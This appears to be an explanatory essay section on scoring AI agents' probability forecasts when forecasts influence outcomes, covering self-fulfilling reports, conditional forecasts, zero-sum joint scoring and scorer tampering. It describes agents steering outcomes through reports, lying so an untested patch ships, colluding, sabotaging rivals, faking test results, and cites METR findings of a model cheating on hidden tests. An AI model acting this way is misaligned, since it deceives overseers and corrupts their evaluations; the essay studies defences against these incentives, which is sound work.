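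An agent can change the outcome through its forecast alone, without sabotaging anything. Suppose the coordinator gives the builder another hour on a patch only if the tester says it is promising. The patch has a 0.5 chance of passing with the extra hour and 0.05 without it. If the tester reports 0.05, the coordinator drops the patch, which makes the report correct. The tester then expects 0.95 points, compared with 0.75 for reporting 0.5 and getting the builder the extra hour. Its record will look well calibrated, but the team will have lost a patch that might have worked.

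### Reports that stay accurate once announced

After an agent announces a probability *r*, the event has probability *f*(*r*). The report is *self-consistent* if *f*(*r*) = *r*, so that it is still accurate once everyone has reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a fixed point and uses it as the standard of honesty. In the example above, 0.05 and 0.5 are both self-consistent, provided the coordinator counts 0.5 as promising. A reply in the online discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests keeping the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases like this one, with at least two self-consistent reports. An agent has less scope to influence the outcome when there is only one.

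Sometimes no self-consistent report exists. Suppose the builder gets the extra hour only if the tester reports less than 0.5, and the patch passes if and only if the builder gets the hour. The patch then passes after any report below 0.5 and fails after any other, so every report is wrong. This requires a sudden jump in the response, because at least one self-consistent report exists whenever *f* is continuous.

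Even then, a proper score rarely makes it the best report. Let α be the agent's influence, the amount by which the event's probability rises per unit of increase in the report. Setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives

$$r-f(r)=\alpha\left(r-\tfrac12\right).$$

The left side is the report's error. It is zero only if the agent has no influence or reports exactly 0.5. With positive influence, the agent reports a probability farther from 0.5 than the true one. If announcing a high probability makes the event less likely, α is negative and the agent reports a probability closer to 0.5 than the true one.

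In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) solved the case where influence is constant and the event's probability becomes α*r* + (1 − α)*p*. The table applies Chan's formula to *p* = 0.7, which is the self-consistent report in every row.

| Influence α | Best report | Probability after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
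| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 |

With an influence of 0.4, the agent claims certainty about an event that happens 82% of the time.

The agent's preferred outcome can also be a terrible one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The probability of a run is

$$f(r)=r-1.5\,(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9),$$

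so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. By this formula, the AI's best report under the Brier score is 1. Announcing a certain run makes one 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.946. The best it can do with a reassuring forecast is about 0.922.

### How far a better score can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes/no events, a developer can choose a score that brings the best report as close as they like to the event's probability after the report is made, as long as the report's influence on that probability stays below a known limit. If that limit is below 1, the score can also bring the best report arbitrarily close to the self-consistent one.

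Oesterheld and colleagues' proof uses scores that grow exponentially with the report, so the penalty for a misreport depends heavily on the probability being reported. To keep the error within 0.01 when influence is at most 0.2, a score of this kind has to penalize a small misreport near 0.9 about 3,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 0.5 (calculated here from the slope condition). A model trained on it would have little incentive to get probabilities near 0.5 right. They also prove that penalties vary exponentially under every score that achieves such a bound, so a different formula won't avoid this problem.

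The guarantee for yes/no forecasts fails when there are three or more outcomes. Any proper score then leaves room for some error, which is roughly proportional to the agent's influence when that influence is small. The guarantee therefore covers a tester that forecasts whether one patch will pass, but not one that forecasts which of three patches will fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated how large the errors get under the Brier score. For yes/no events with constant influence up to 0.5, the worst error is half the influence, so an agent with an influence of 0.2 can be off by 0.1. They also generated random responses for events with five outcomes and found the best report in 948 cases. On average, that report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent report, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps over all five probabilities. The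 median error was 0.076. The random responses weren't fitted to a real audience, so these results show that sizeable errors are easy to produce but don't measure how large the errors would be in a team of agents.

Chan considers adding audits with a penalty that grows with the square of the misreport. This reduces the exaggeration, but no finite penalty eliminates it under a strictly proper score. If the agent instead receives a fixed reward and is still audited, honesty is its best strategy, because its only incentive is to avoid the penalty. However, the auditor would have to know what the probability was before the agent reported. Chan also doubts that such a penalty carries over to algorithmic systems.

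### Taking away credit for influence

A developer can instead train the agent so that it earns nothing for changing the outcome. The developer records what happened after a report, holds that outcome fixed, and adjusts the agent toward the report that would have scored best against it. Each repetition replaces *r* with *f*(*r*). With *p* = 0.7 and an influence of 0.2, an agent that starts at 0.5 moves on average to 0.66, then to 0.692, and settles at 0.7.

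In the bank example, an agent that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. The training no longer favours a bank run, but it doesn't favour a safe bank either.

Turtel and colleagues' training on news events had this feature, because they scored all eight answers to a question against the same recorded outcome. That removes the reward for influence during training, but Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might still manipulate outcomes once it is deployed where it can. Developers could also select for manipulation if they keep the models whose forecasts come true most often.

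Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the agent on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its report and the probability that the report brought about. For a yes/no event, two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ under the same report are enough:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-y_1)(r-y_2)\big]=(r-f(r))^2.$$

The expected value of this loss is zero at every self-consistent report, so an agent that minimises it gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The team could get two outcomes by having the builder write two separate patches after the tester's report. But a possible bank run has only one outcome, so *y*₁ equals *y*₂ and the formula reduces to the ordinary Brier loss.

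### Forecasts that choose the action

A coordinator can block the tester's influence by asking for two probabilities: the chance that the patch passes if the builder gets another hour, and the chance that it passes if the builder doesn't. Once the coordinator's response is fixed, the forecast has no other way to affect the patch. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a developer knows only which things influence which, such a forecast is certain to have a correct answer exactly when all of its effect on the outcome goes through the response it is conditional on. If the builder also reads the tester's numbers and puts in less effort as a result, the forecast can again affect whether the patch passes.

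Conditional forecasts give the tester a different way to influence the outcome, because the coordinator uses them to decide which patch to ship. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010). Adapted to the team, the example gives patch A a 0.5 chance of passing and patch B a 0.25 chance. The coordinator ships whichever patch gets the higher report and runs the hidden tests only on that patch.

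If the reviewer is honest, A ships and the reviewer's expected Brier score is 0.75. If the reviewer reports 0.2 for A and stays honest about B, B ships and the reviewer's expected score rises to 0.81. Nobody discovers the lie because A is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is one adviser and the coordinator always takes the option that looks best.

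The coordinator could avoid this result by testing both patches. If it can take only one action, it could choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide the adviser's score by the probability it gave the chosen option. An adviser then can't be sure a lie will go unscored, but the coordinator must sometimes ship a patch it expects to fail.

It can also reward the adviser more when the shipped patch passes. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to this reward makes the forecast honest as well. The RLCR reward described earlier has this form. An honest adviser that gets *y* − (*r* − *y*)² for the shipped patch expects *p*², which is 0.25 for A and 0.06 for B, so it does better by recommending A.

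### Paying advisers to beat each other

Paying for good outcomes requires someone to say beforehand how good each outcome is. That is easy when the goal is to pass tests, but hard when a decision has many kinds of consequences. Hudson's joint scoring avoids the problem by using two or more advisers:

1. Each adviser states probabilities for the outcomes of every available action.
2. The coordinator takes the action it likes best.
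3. Each adviser earns its proper score for that action minus the average score of the others.

The payments always add up to zero. If the coordinator picks a more predictable action, every honest adviser's score rises by the same amount, and the increases cancel out.

The table applies this to patches A and B. The reviewer and the tester both know the true probabilities, 0.5 and 0.25, and the coordinator averages their reports.

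| Reviewer's reports (A, B) | Tester's reports (A, B) | Shipped | Reviewer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | −0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | −0.42 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | +0.09 |

If both advisers understate A, they steer the coordinator to B, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that with two such advisers, every equilibrium leads to the best action and honest reports about it. The proof also covers larger groups if the coordinator believes the most favourable report on each action. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes and advisers alike, only zero-sum ones have this property, so a developer is unlikely to get it by accident.

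The guarantee is weaker for actions that the coordinator doesn't take. Advisers have no reason to lie about those actions, but no strict reason to be accurate either. A large enough error is still risky, because a rival could make that action look attractive and win points when the coordinator takes it.

Hudson tested the idea by training neural networks to forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, while a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose an action. Networks trained without competition learned to steer the choice toward predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action were the most accurate, but their forecasts across all actions got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In another test, zero-sum training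 between two slightly different predictions from one network also removed steering the network had already learned. The decision-maker chose partly at random, which by itself discourages dishonest forecasts. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with language models.

### How much rests on shared beliefs

The proofs assume that all advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose the tester knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both patches. It then scores 0.75 whatever happens, so the reviewer earns its own Brier score minus a constant and again has a motive to steer the decision. By reporting 0.2 for A, the reviewer lowers A's average to 0.35, below B's 0.375. B then ships, and the reviewer expects to gain 0.06 instead of 0.

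A team with roles fits this assumption badly, because the developer deliberately gives the agents different evidence. An adviser's best report for a patch is then its chance of passing *given that the coordinator picks it*, and the coordinator's choice is a clue to what the other adviser saw.

Two copies of one model with the same evidence come closer to meeting the assumption. But if each copy realises that the other will always report the same number as it does, it knows its payment will be zero whatever it reports. Competition therefore constrains the copies' reports only if each treats the other's report as fixed.

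In an online exchange about an early version of the proposal, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether two advisers with the same information needed to compete. He suggested that one could recommend an action and be rewarded more when the result is good, while the other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. This works even if the two have different beliefs. Hudson replied that it requires a stated measure of how good the result is, while joint scoring does not. Oesterheld countered that the coordinator only has to judge the one outcome that occurs, and that comparing whole probability distributions may be harder. For the example team, Oesterheld's approach looks better because passing the hidden tests already provides the measure it needs.

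When advisers can act as well as forecast, joint scoring doesn't stop them from changing the outcome, and it rewards an adviser for making a rival wrong. If the reviewer honestly reports a 0.7 chance that the patch works, the tester can report 0, break the patch and win 0.49 points.

Collusion also weakens the scheme, though not through the arbitrage described earlier. Because the advisers' points add up to zero, they can't gain or lose any as a group, so if both want B to ship for some other reason, such as a selection benefit, they can understate A together. The coordinator's only protection is the 0.09 that either adviser could gain by breaking the agreement, and a larger benefit would outweigh it. According to one reply in the discussion, if training works well, advisers can collude only rarely, or in a burst that training then eliminates. Here, that would require training to reward each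 adviser separately and let it discover the 0.09 it could gain by telling the truth.

### The scorer as a target

An agent can also change what the scorer records without changing the patch. If the builder can edit the file that stores the test results, it can report a probability of 1, write "passed" in the file and get a perfect Brier score every time.

Tampering also makes honest reports misleading, because a proper score rewards agents for predicting the *recorded* outcome. If the reviewer notices that the builder has copied the hidden tests' answers into the patch, it scores best by reporting a probability close to 1, even if the patch fixes nothing. The coordinator then gets an accurate forecast of whether the patch will pass the tests, rather than whether it works.

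In June, METR (2026) described how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR was estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

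| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

A developer who scores probabilities must also decide how to count patches that pass by cheating. Suppose 30 of 100 patches pass fairly, 20 pass by cheating and 50 fail. The pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 37.5% if the developer excludes those 20 patches and 50% if cheating counts as success. A reviewer that reports 0.5 on every patch is calibrated if cheating counts as success, but 20 percentage points too high if it counts as failure. The developer should choose the rule before the agents report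 and tell them which event they are forecasting.

METR (2026) reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack during an evaluation, apparently more to understand how the scorer worked than to steal the answers.

Both evaluations judged agents on completing tasks, so neither tested probability reports. They show that some current agents will try to manipulate a scorer, but not whether agents rewarded with a Brier score would do so, or whether they would then report the probability of the real event or of the doctored one.

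METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. But it adds that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.
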